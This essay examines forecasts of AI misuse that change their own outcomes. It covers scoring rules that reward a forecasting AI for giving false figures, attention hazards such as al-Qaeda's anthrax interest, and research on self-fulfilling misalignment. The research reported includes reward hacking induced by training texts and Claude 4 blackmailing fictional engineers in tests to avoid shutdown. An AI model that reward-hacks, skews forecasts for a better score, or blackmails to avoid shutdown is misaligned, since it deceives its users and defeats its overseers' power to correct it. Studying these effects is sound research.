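Nobody seems to have measured how strongly people react to forecasts of AI misuse, and the quarter of a point in the example is invented. Real numbers could come from prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that researchers have to estimate how much a change in the price changes the outcome, not just show that prices move. The evidence so far is mixed. Published probabilities seem to influence donors, party officials and journalists far more than ordinary voters. If forecasts of misuse work in the same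 way, the reaction function depends mainly on a few companies and agencies. Researchers could then more easily ask how they would react, but the function would also be more likely to jump.

### When no figure is correct

Suppose the risk to the payment network is again 30 percent if nobody acts, but this time only the regulators can act. If the announced risk is at least 20 percent, they order precautions that cut the actual risk to 5 percent. Otherwise, they do nothing.

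| Announced risk | What the regulators do | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | 30% |
| 19% | Nothing | 30% |
| 20% | Order precautions | 5% |
| 30% | Order precautions | 5% |

No announced figure is correct. Anything below 20 percent is too low, because the actual risk is then 30 percent, and anything from 20 percent up is too high, because the risk is then 5 percent. On the graph, the reaction function jumps from above the 45-degree line to below it without touching it. A forecaster using trial and error would announce 30 percent, then 5, then 30 again, and never get any closer. Even a forecaster who understood the danger and the regulators perfectly could not publish a figure that would still be true after its publication, unless the forecast were conditional on what the regulators do.

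*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example about COVID-19. If the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. Otherwise they do nothing, and many cases occur.

Scholars disagree about how often reactions jump like this. Grunberg and Modigliani thought their conditions were "normally fulfilled", and Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. Harel collects objections from later critics. A candidate in a town with ten voters can get 20 or 30 percent of the vote but not 25. Newspapers round forecasts, so readers cannot react differently to 42.8752 percent and 43 percent. Shoppers treat $39.99 and $40 as very different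 prices.

How much these gaps matter depends on the size of the jump where it crosses the 45-degree line. If rounding puts the best available forecast off by half a point, the error hardly matters. In the regulator example, the jump is 25 points, and every possible announcement is wrong by at least 10 points. Official thresholds can cause jumps like this. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions American schools where counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off.

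A forecaster's uncertainty about the regulators' threshold can smooth out the jump. Suppose the regulators have never said exactly where their threshold is, and the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 15 and 25 percent. Raising the announced forecast from 15 to 25 percent then steadily raises the chance that the regulators act. At about 19.3 percent, that chance is 43 percent, and the overall risk is (0.43 × 5) + (0.57 × 30), which is also about 19.3 percent. So a self-consistent forecast exists, given what the forecaster knows. An uncertain threshold probably describes most real regulators better than a published one does. A government that ties its response to an exact forecast probability, to be clear and predictable, can therefore make a correct forecast impossible.

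### Defenders, inventors and attackers

Harel sorts self-defeating reactions into three kinds, based on whether anyone can predict them and whether people are trying to make the forecast wrong.

| Kind of reaction | Can anyone predict it? | Are people trying to falsify the forecast? | Example in AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | No | Defenders who install known safeguards |
| Strong | No | No | Inventors of new defences |
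| Vicious | Sometimes | Yes | Attackers who want to discredit the forecaster |

"Weak" describes the problem the reaction causes for forecasters, not the size of its effect. A bank that drops voice checks after reading a forecast reacts weakly in this sense, even if doing so prevents every theft. The bank wants to protect its customers' money and doesn't care whether the forecaster is right. The theorem covers such reactions if they are continuous, but Harel argues that they often aren't.

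A strong reaction is a creative one, as when the engineer in Harel's asteroid example invents a way to stop the collision. Harel argues that a correct forecast is then always impossible, because nobody can write down the reaction function. If forecasters could say in advance what the engineer would invent, the invention would already exist. Harel admits that the same difficulty arises when nobody has published a forecast, since people invent things anyway, but he thinks an alarming forecast makes such surprises more likely.

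"Always impossible" seems too strong for forecasts that give probabilities. A forecaster doesn't have to know what the invention will be, only how likely someone is to come up with one that works. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a warning about voice cloning will prompt a cheap and reliable way to detect cloned voices, the forecaster can include that chance in the announced probability. The estimate may well be bad, since there is little experience to base it on, but bad estimates are an ordinary problem in forecasting. Harel's argument works much better against a flat statement that something will happen.

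A vicious reaction is one that people choose because it makes the forecast false. Harel describes it as a game in which a scientist publishes a prediction and an agent who controls the outcome then picks any other value, so the scientist always loses. Grunberg and Modigliani knew about this exception and compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show the coin first, but they doubted that it mattered in practice. A reader's comment on the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of a friend who runs a half-marathon in whatever time will prove your prediction wrong.

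Harel thinks vicious reactions are more common than that. He imagines wheat growers who dislike a government-controlled price. They deliberately grow less than the ministry's economist predicted, accept a loss that year, and use the shortage to argue that the economist cannot be trusted. He suggests that firms may do the same when governments cap prices, as Hungary has done with some foods. But a simpler explanation for shortages under price caps is that producing less pays when the price is low. Harel accepts that his account doesn't rule out other explanations and that firms would hide such a strategy if they used it.

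Attackers don't usually set out to make forecasts wrong. A criminal who uses AI to steal money wants the money. If a forecast leads hospitals to improve their security, the criminal may attack schools instead, which makes the forecast about hospitals wrong. This reaction is easy to predict, but it can still make accurate forecasting difficult. Suppose a gang will attack either hospitals or schools, and defenders protect whichever target has the higher forecast probability. The gang then attacks the other. The only forecast that can remain accurate is 50 percent for each, because it gives the gang no reason to prefer either target, but it doesn't help defenders decide which one to protect.

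A truly vicious attacker would have to care about the forecaster's reputation. For example, a hacking group working for a government might hold back for a year after a widely publicised warning, so that the forecasters look like alarmists and fewer people listen the next time. This would make sense only if discrediting them were worth more to the group than a year of attacks. For AI misuse, Grunberg and Modigliani were probably right that the vicious case is rare. Inventors and official thresholds are likely to cause forecasters more trouble.

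### Why the usual scoring rules reward the wrong figure

The discussion so far assumes that forecasters try to be accurate. Forecasting tournaments and researchers use proper scoring rules to encourage this. Under such a rule, an honest forecast earns the best expected score, provided that the forecast does not affect the event. John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956, and most later work assumes it.

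The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who announces a 24 percent risk of the attack on the payment network scores 0.76², or about 0.58, if the attack happens, and 0.24², or about 0.06, if it doesn't. If the actual risk is 24 percent, the expected score is 0.182.

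As Boeken and colleagues explain, the expected Brier score is the sum of two parts:

expected score = (announced risk − actual risk)² + actual risk × (1 − actual risk)

The first part measures the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the actual risk is 50 percent. Normally the forecaster can't change the second part and can improve the score only by reducing the error. But when people react to the forecast, the forecaster can also improve the score by making the event easier to predict.

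| Announced risk | Actual risk | Error part | Unpredictability part | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 24% | 0 | 0.1824 | 0.182 |
| 28% | 23% | 0.0025 | 0.1771 | 0.180 |
| 30% | 22.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1744 | 0.180 |
| 35% | 21.25% | 0.0189 | 0.1673 | 0.186 |

In the first example, where the reaction is gentle and continuous, the only accurate forecast is 24 percent, but a forecaster gets a better expected score by announcing 28 percent. The higher forecast alarms people more, which lowers the actual risk to 23 percent. The forecast is then five points too high, but the risk is further from 50 percent, so the outcome is easier to predict, and this improves the score by more than the error reduces it. The best score comes from announcing about 28.3 percent. Even a forecaster who forgets that people will react and announces 30 percent scores better than one who announces 24 percent.

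The rule rewards overstatement here, which makes the attack less likely, but it rewards understatement when the risk is high. Suppose the risk without any announcement is 90 percent and people react as before. The self-consistent forecast is now 72 percent, and the best-scoring one is about 68 percent. Announcing 68 percent instead of 72 raises the actual risk to about 73 percent, which is closer to certainty and therefore easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about the Brier score will exaggerate risks below 50 percent and understate those above it.

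In both examples, the error of the best-scoring announcement equals the strength of the reaction multiplied by the distance between the announced risk and 50 percent. For the payment network, that is 0.25 × 21.7, or 5.4 points. The error is therefore zero when people don't react, and largest when they react strongly to a forecast far from 50 percent.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the Brier score to every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only the honest forecast normally gets the best mark. For any such rule, some reactions make a false forecast score better than the only correct one. Under fairly mild assumptions about which reactions are likely, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations of 948 random reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from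 the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors.

For events that either happen or don't, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, as long as the strength of people's reaction to the forecast has a known limit. These rules are useless in practice because the stakes have to grow exponentially along the probability scale. A forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67 percent and a few cents near 50 percent. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule works.

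Forecasts that give a separate prediction for each option have a similar weakness. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. The forecaster falsely predicts a jam on Route A, so everyone takes Route B. The forecaster then scores very well on Route B, and nobody finds out that the Route A forecast was false. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent such manipulation for every way people might choose between the options.

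One of their solutions is to score only the forecast's error and leave out the outcome's unpredictability. In the payment example, the 24 percent forecast would then score 0 and the 28 percent forecast 0.0025, so the honest forecast would again score better. But someone has to estimate the actual risk from what happened, which takes at least two comparable cases for each option, and far more for a reliable estimate. That is feasible for forecasts about thousands of customers' accounts, but not for a single catastrophic attack. Their other solution is to pay the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out for the person who uses the forecast, with a small bonus for accuracy.

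The reward for cheating in the payment example is less than 0.003 per forecast. A human forecaster would hardly notice it and may have much stronger reasons to exaggerate, such as publicity. Oesterheld and colleagues are more worried about AI systems built to make predictions and trained to score well, because a very capable system might learn to exploit even a small advantage.

Much depends on how developers train such a system. If it treats the probabilities as fixed when choosing its forecast, then adjusts after seeing how people react, it can settle on a self-consistent forecast, as the forecaster did by trial and error. Oesterheld and colleagues show that something similar happens in prediction markets when each trader is too small to influence the price much. Problems arise when a forecaster takes the forecast's effect into account and is free to exploit it.

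### Accurate forecasts that are not worth having

Machine learning researchers call a forecast "performative" if it influences what it predicts, and they distinguish two senses in which such a forecast can be best. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would better fit the events that result from publishing it. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error when each possible forecast is scored against the events it would cause. In the payment example with the Brier score, 24 percent is stable and 28.3 percent is optimal.

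Perdomo, who helped to develop this framework, returned in 2025 to the question that Grunberg and Modigliani had asked. He proved that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however people react and however many jumps the reaction function has. The proof also answers Palacio-Vera's objection, because the forecaster doesn't need to know the reaction function and can learn what is needed by publishing forecasts and watching what happens.

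Forecasts are "accurate" here if they are calibrated. For example, of the events given a forecast of about 20 percent, about 20 percent happen, and the same is true within particular groups, such as hospitals or banks. When no single figure is correct, the forecaster has to choose between figures at random to stay calibrated.

In the regulator example, the forecaster would announce 20 percent about two times in five and 19.9 percent the rest of the time. The regulators order precautions after the first figure and not after the second. The attack therefore happens in (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 30) = 20 percent of cases, so the forecasts of about 20 percent are accurate over the whole record.

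Perdomo's method finds such mixtures by keeping a record of past errors. For each figure the forecaster might announce, one version checks how far earlier forecasts near that figure were too high or too low. It then picks a figure at which the overestimates and underestimates balance. The original theorem needed people's reactions to be continuous, but this method needs only the forecaster's error calculation to be continuous. The final forecaster uses one of the prediction rules from this process, picked at random. Halving the errors takes about four times as many forecasts. A government that publishes a risk for every hospital every month could use the method, but it would not help someone making a single forecast, because one event cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

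The method also has a stranger defect, which Perdomo himself emphasises. In the regulator example, the forecaster's record looks excellent although every forecast was wrong, since the actual risk was always either 5 or 30 percent. The regulators took precautions in only two cases out of five, based on a meaningless difference of a tenth of a point. If the forecaster had announced 20 percent every time, every forecast would have been 15 points too high, but the attack would have happened in 5 percent of cases instead of 20. The calibrated forecasts also have a much worse Brier score, about 0.16 against 0.07 for the constant forecast.

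In Perdomo's example, an event happens with a probability one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast can match the event's actual probability, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated. These forecasts are about as uninformative as a coin toss, and no other forecast would have a worse expected squared error. A forecaster who always announces 0 would be right 99 percent of the time, because the event would almost never happen.

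Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster of social events has to influence them as well as describe them. But accuracy doesn't determine which outcome the forecaster should bring about. In his example, a forecaster who always announces 100 percent is also right 99 percent of the time, because the event then almost always happens. If the event is an attack on a hospital, this forecaster is as accurate as the other forecaster but causes nearly all of the attacks.

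## When does a warning make the harm more likely?

Unlike viruses or asteroids, the criminals, terrorists and hostile governments who might misuse AI can read forecasts of what they will do. A public warning reaches them at the same time as the people it should protect. It may also excite companies and governments that want the technology, and it may end up in AI training data. If these effects are strong enough, the warning becomes a self-fulfilling forecast.

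### Giving attackers ideas

After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. In 2004 Cullison published some of the files in *The Atlantic*, including a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading about biological weapons, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying about how easy they were to make. The two men started a weapons programme the next month.

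The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, which reproduces part of the message, suggests that the warning al-Zawahiri had in mind may have been a November 1997 television appearance by the American defense secretary, William Cohen. Cohen held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

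Attackers rarely say in private that a warning gave them the idea, so this is strong evidence. But al-Qaeda may have wanted such weapons anyway. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work on them to a "longstanding ambition" and notes that bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty, though he said so in 1998, after Cohen's broadcast. Al-Qaeda had had a committee for weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, which is better evidence. George Tenet, the former head of the CIA, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The warnings probably didn't create al-Qaeda's ambition, but they may have steered it towards biological weapons.

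A warning can draw attackers' attention to a weakness, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls an "attention hazard". He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information can be specific data or a general idea. Even information already in the open literature can be hazardous, because an attacker has countless ways of doing harm and has to work out which are worth trying. When defenders concentrate publicly on their worst weakness, they help the attacker choose among them.

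Al-Qaeda's programme failed. Its budget was $2,000 to $4,000, and the first scientist it recruited complained about the lack of money and never obtained what he needed. His successor had to abandon the laboratory in October 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and had failed with anthrax too. The claim that had caught al-Zawahiri's interest, that these weapons were easy to make, was therefore badly exaggerated. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it leaves out some of the danger. A false claim that an attack is easy can lead people to attempt one when they would never have tried had they known how hard it was. Some of them will fail, but a more competent group might succeed.

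Keeping quiet also has risks. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, since an attacker who notices one may conclude that the information is valuable. He adds that one "likes to believe" that studying dangers reduces them on balance, which is a reasonable hope but not a finding. For most AI misuse, attackers don't need a warning to give them the idea. Fraudsters had begun using cloned voices by 2019, and they can learn what new tools do from product announcements. Attention hazards matter most for rare and catastrophic attacks, because few of the people who might want to carry one out will already have thought of it.

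### Attracting people who want to build it

People who warn that a technology could threaten humanity also imply that it will be extremely powerful, and investors and generals may notice only the claim about power. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Marcus argues that this happened with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Those who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow it down, but Marcus says they gave AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich, and encouraged the White House to think that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He partly blames this hype for the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, whose CEO, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for drones without human control. The Pentagon then signed a contract with OpenAI.

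Marcus also thinks the warnings were wrong about how soon AGI would arrive. That part of his case has weakened as models have improved, but the rest doesn't depend on it, because an accurate warning would attract builders just as well.

In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj describes a more direct mechanism, in which people who feared AI went to work on it. Amodei and Paul Christiano helped invent a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned programs that only continued a text into useful assistants. A small group with similar worries found that models improve predictably as they get bigger, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for one language model, although many of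 his colleagues were sceptical.

Some people who benefited from the warnings agree that they helped. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early pessimist about AI, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by helping the AI company DeepMind get funding. Altman may have been teasing, but fear of what AI might do was one reason he and others founded OpenAI.

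Forecasts can also speed up an industry by giving companies a date to beat. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chipmakers adopted it as a shared timetable, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any firm that missed the timetable would fall behind its rivals. An AI company that believes a competitor will have AGI by 2030 has the same reason to hurry, whether the date came from an enthusiast or a pessimist.

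There is a good case that the race would have happened anyway. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. Most of the money came after ChatGPT, when investors could see that millions of people wanted the product. Marcus himself writes that the United States and China will both have their own language models "no matter what", and henryaj concedes that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Nobody has separated the effect of the warnings from the effect of the enthusiasts' promises.

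The warnings probably helped to start particular companies and brought large language models forward somewhat, but they probably didn't cause the race. Bringing a technology forward can still do harm. Bostrom describes a country with a large lead in weapons that invests heavily in new ones. Its secrets leak, its enemies catch up, and both sides reach the most destructive weapons sooner than they otherwise would have. The physicist Leo Szilard was more careful. When he realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb, he urged his colleagues to keep the idea quiet, and he pressed the American government to build one only once he thought Germany was doing so.

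The same warnings drew people into AI safety research, so a full account would have to weigh that work against the lost time. The argument applies mainly to warnings about how powerful AI will become, because a warning about something like voice fraud gives a government no reason to build a bigger model.

### Reassuring people who still have work to do

A low forecast of risk can do harm if it is low only because the forecaster expects people to take precautions. In the earlier example about cloned voices, the chance of large thefts was 80 percent if banks kept their voice checks and 20 percent if they dropped them. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the banks will drop them and publishes a forecast of 20 percent. The banks read this, decide that voice checks are safe enough, and keep them, which raises the chance of large thefts to 80 percent.

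Success can mislead people in the same way. Sri Lanka had millions of malaria cases a year in the 1940s. Spraying houses with DDT cut this to fewer than 20 by 1963. The government then stopped spraying, and in 1969 there were about half a million cases. Weather that helped mosquitoes breed played a part, but officials had also taken the low number of cases, which was a result of the spraying, as evidence that they no longer needed to spray.

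HIV in Britain is a more doubtful example. High-risk sex among gay men seems to have increased from 1990, the year the Day committee cut the official AIDS forecast. But positive HIV tests had started rising earlier, and there is no evidence that the men had heard of the new forecast.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasts of slow progress toward AGI may make people complacent, though they don't measure this. They report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 when the survey was repeated a year later. A government that had planned its safeguards around the first survey would have had to move its schedule up by 13 years to match the second.

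Good news is still worth publishing, because people who hear only alarming figures may stop listening or decide that nothing can help. Reassurance is dangerous mainly when readers don't realise that the good outcome depends on their own efforts.

### Teaching AI models to misbehave

Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. In later training, the company rewards it for behaving as a helpful assistant and for solving problems. Some of the text in the first stage consists of predictions that AI systems will deceive people and seize power. A model might learn from this that deceiving people is what an AI does, and act accordingly. The AI researcher Alex Turner has called this "self-fulfilling misalignment". (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers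 did not intend. This is a different danger from people misusing AI, but the same authors often warn of both.)

People usually cite an Anthropic experiment reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents about Claude's habits. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing what the user wanted. Another described a Claude that never did this. Neither set included examples of cheating. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the second lowered it to 3.5 percent.

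*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that publishing descriptions of how AI might go wrong could make those dangers more likely. The AI Futures Project has responded to the same complaint about its scenario *AI 2027*. Its main reply is that later training matters much more than pretraining. In Anthropic's experiment, realistic later training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour, although Hu and colleagues found that some small effects remained. The group also argues that one more story adds very little to what already exists, and that if the problem turns out to be real, companies should clean their training data instead of asking everyone to stop talking about AI.

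As evidence, the AI Futures Project pointed out that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the assistant it had learned to be, not like the Terminator. But in Anthropic's tests, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down.

Three sets of results from 2026 allow a better assessment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to test the idea by controlling what models read in pretraining. The researchers trained four versions of a small model and gave each version thousands of dilemmas with a good and a bad option. In one dilemma, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. Only some of the dilemmas resembled situations in the texts that the researchers had added to the pretraining data.

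| What the model read | Bad choices, dilemmas like the added texts | Bad choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus texts about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus texts about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects its answers. But the filter removed science fiction and general discussion of AI along with the warnings, so the drop from 45 to 31 percent doesn't show how much harm the warnings did. The texts about bad behaviour had a small effect, and none on the other dilemmas. Producing that small effect took about 5 billion extra tokens (words or pieces of words), equal to 50,000 reports of 100,000 tokens each. The AI Futures Project seems to be right about how much influence a single forecast has.

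Later training did not remove all the differences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the one trained with extra texts about good behaviour. Contrary to the hypothesis, the model trained with extra texts about bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to more bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of it. A summary of an earlier version of the study, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reported that further training on harmless material moved models back towards their original behaviour. However, the models were small, and choosing between two written options is very different from taking action.

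In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI reports training a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, on part of the same collection of texts. The texts still had some effect on the model's answers to the dilemmas after it was trained to reason through mathematics and coding problems, but the effect mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and tasks. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the model trained on texts about bad AI did better than the one trained on texts about good AI. These results support the AI Futures Project's view, especially because the later training included no safety lessons. However, OpenAI used less text than Tice and colleagues and added it after pretraining, which may have weakened its effect.

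In May 2026 Anthropic offered an explanation for the blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

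To test this explanation, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories of AI behaving admirably and on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. But good stories could help even if bad stories didn't cause the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour to close to zero by training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas.

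The AI Futures Project was therefore right that later training can overcome what a model has read, but too confident that it would do so in situations the training doesn't cover. The argument that one warning is a drop in the ocean matters more when deciding whether to publish. AI companies can also filter the warning out of their data or add better stories, so its possible effect on models is a weak reason not to publish it. The risk that terrorists will learn from it is different, because nobody can filter what they read.

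### Who reads it, who acts first, and how specific it is

A warning helps whichever side learns more from it. When fraudsters already use cloned voices and their victims have never heard of voice cloning, a public warning helps the victims. Cohen's broadcast was more dangerous because American specialists already knew about anthrax, while al-Zawahiri, by his own account, had not given such weapons much thought.

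Whether a warning makes the harm more likely also depends on how quickly defenders act. Suppose ten groups a year attempt some attack and each has a 20 percent chance of success, so that two succeed on average. A warning attracts five more groups, but it also leads defenders to take precautions that halve the chance of success. Fifteen groups with a 10 percent chance will succeed an average of 1.5 times a year, so the warning has helped. But if the precautions take a year to install, an average of three attacks will succeed in that first year, one more than without the warning, and it will take another two years to make up the difference. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the later reduction may come too late.

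The security firm Calif dealt with this problem by telling the people who maintain PHP about its flaws some ten weeks before the public heard. A private warning works when a few people can fix the problem, but not when the defenders are everyone who might answer a call from a cloned voice, or when a government will act only after voters become alarmed.

A specific warning mostly helps attackers if it explains how to carry out an attack, and mostly helps defenders if it identifies a missing protection, although attackers can use that information too. Vague warnings aren't necessarily safer. Cohen gave no instructions, but he told any attacker who was watching that the weapon was small and deadly, and he left most viewers with nothing they could do about it. A general warning that AI will be immensely powerful gives companies and governments a reason to build it, but doesn't help a bank or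 a hospital work out what to fix.

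## How do people respond to warnings and to false alarms?

Psychologists have tested frightening messages in experiments since the 1950s. Typically, some people read or watch a message about a danger, such as tetanus, and what to do about it. Others get a milder message or none, and the researchers compare the two groups. Health campaigners call the frightening messages "fear appeals" and have argued for decades about whether fear persuades people or just makes them stop listening.

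Frightening messages persuade people a little, on average. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 articles covering 27,372 people and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average person who got the frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61 percent of the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would be 50 percent. Results varied a lot between studies, but they identified no circumstances in which frightening messages generally backfired.

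Making a moderately frightening message more frightening doesn't seem to help. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages did no better. The estimate is imprecise, but it gives campaigners no reason to exaggerate a danger that is already alarming.

### Telling people what works

Fear appeals, which warn people about a threat, work better when they also say that the recommended action is effective or that people are able to take it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 for messages that did this and 0.21 for messages that did not. Fear appeals were also about twice as effective when they asked people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, as when they asked for a lasting change of habit.

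In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated two kinds of reassurance, telling people that they can take the recommended action and telling them that the action works. They used 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes.

| What the message tells people | Effect with this statement | Effect without it |
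|---|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| You are able to do it | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that a vaccine prevents tetanus seems to help, while telling them that getting vaccinated is easy makes little difference. Most of this evidence comes from comparing separate experiments, which may also differ in other ways. Only one experiment varied the two statements independently.

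Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that fear can make people avoid a subject or resist the message. Strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also made a strong case for the recommended action.

These experiments can tell us only a limited amount about AI, partly because intentions are much easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured what people did. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

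The other problem is that about 80 percent of the messages Bigsby and Albarracín examined concerned health. In the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, the average effect was 0.06, which is close to zero. A person can prevent their own tetanus but can't do much alone about a polluted river. Similarly, a family can act on a warning about cloned voices by agreeing to hang up and call back, but a person can't do much alone about a warning that AI may cause human extinction.

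### Which risk, and from whom

In Kenya, the economist Pascaline Dupas tested whether specific information works better than a general warning. Teenage girls there were several times more likely to have HIV than boys of the same age, partly because many had sex with older men. The official school curriculum taught pupils to avoid sex until marriage but not that some partners were riskier than others. Only 29 percent of the girls surveyed knew that men over 25 were more likely to have HIV than teenage boys.

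*Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information* (Dupas, 2011) describes a trial in 328 primary schools. In 71 randomly chosen schools, a visitor spent 40 minutes with the oldest pupils, showed a short film about "sugar daddies", and wrote HIV rates from a nearby city on the blackboard. The rate was 4 percent among boys aged 15 to 19 and 32 percent among men in their thirties. Separately, teachers in half of the 328 schools received training in the official curriculum.

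Dupas used pregnancy as a sign of unprotected sex. Within a year, 5.4 percent of girls in the schools without the visit had started childbearing. The visit cut this by 1.5 percentage points, or 28 percent. Among girls who became pregnant, the average age gap with the father was 1.7 years smaller in the schools that had the visit. The teacher training had no detectable effect on pregnancies, although pupils in those schools learned more about HIV.

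The 28 percent figure is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and Dupas did not measure HIV infections. The trial also does not fully isolate the effect of specificity, because the visit included a film and an outsider, and a curriculum that recommends waiting for marriage does nothing to discourage girls from marrying young. Still, the smaller age gap is what one would expect if the girls had used the numbers on the blackboard. They could act on those numbers by choosing a different partner, which many evidently found easier than giving up sex.

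### When the danger seems unavoidable

People who think they are already doomed have little reason to be careful. Suppose someone has had unprotected sex four times and believes each time carried the same risk of HIV infection. The chance that a fifth time will infect them is that risk multiplied by the chance that they escaped infection the first four times.

| Believed risk each time | Chance of already having HIV | Extra chance from a fifth time |
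|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 59% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 94% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.009% |

This person has more reason to stop as the risk they perceive rises to about 20 percent, but less as it rises further, because they have less left to lose. At 90 percent, they have almost nothing left to lose.

Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death*, tested this idea in 70 villages in southern Malawi. People there greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. The median person in the comparison group thought that having unprotected sex once with a randomly chosen local partner carried a 40 percent chance of infection. In half of the villages, interviewers told people that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10 percent chance of catching HIV in a year. (Kerwin calculates that this is roughly 1 in 1,000 each time, but the interviewers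 gave only the yearly figure.)

Kerwin followed up 1,292 people one to four months later. Most of those who had heard the lower figure reported slightly more sex than the comparison group, as one would expect if they were less afraid. But in the tenth of the sample with the highest initial estimates of the risk, the information cut reported sex by 49 percent. An earlier version of the paper, Kerwin (2018), reports that a 1 percent increase in the perceived risk reduced risky sex by 2.3 percent among people with the lowest estimates but increased it by 2.9 percent among those with the highest.

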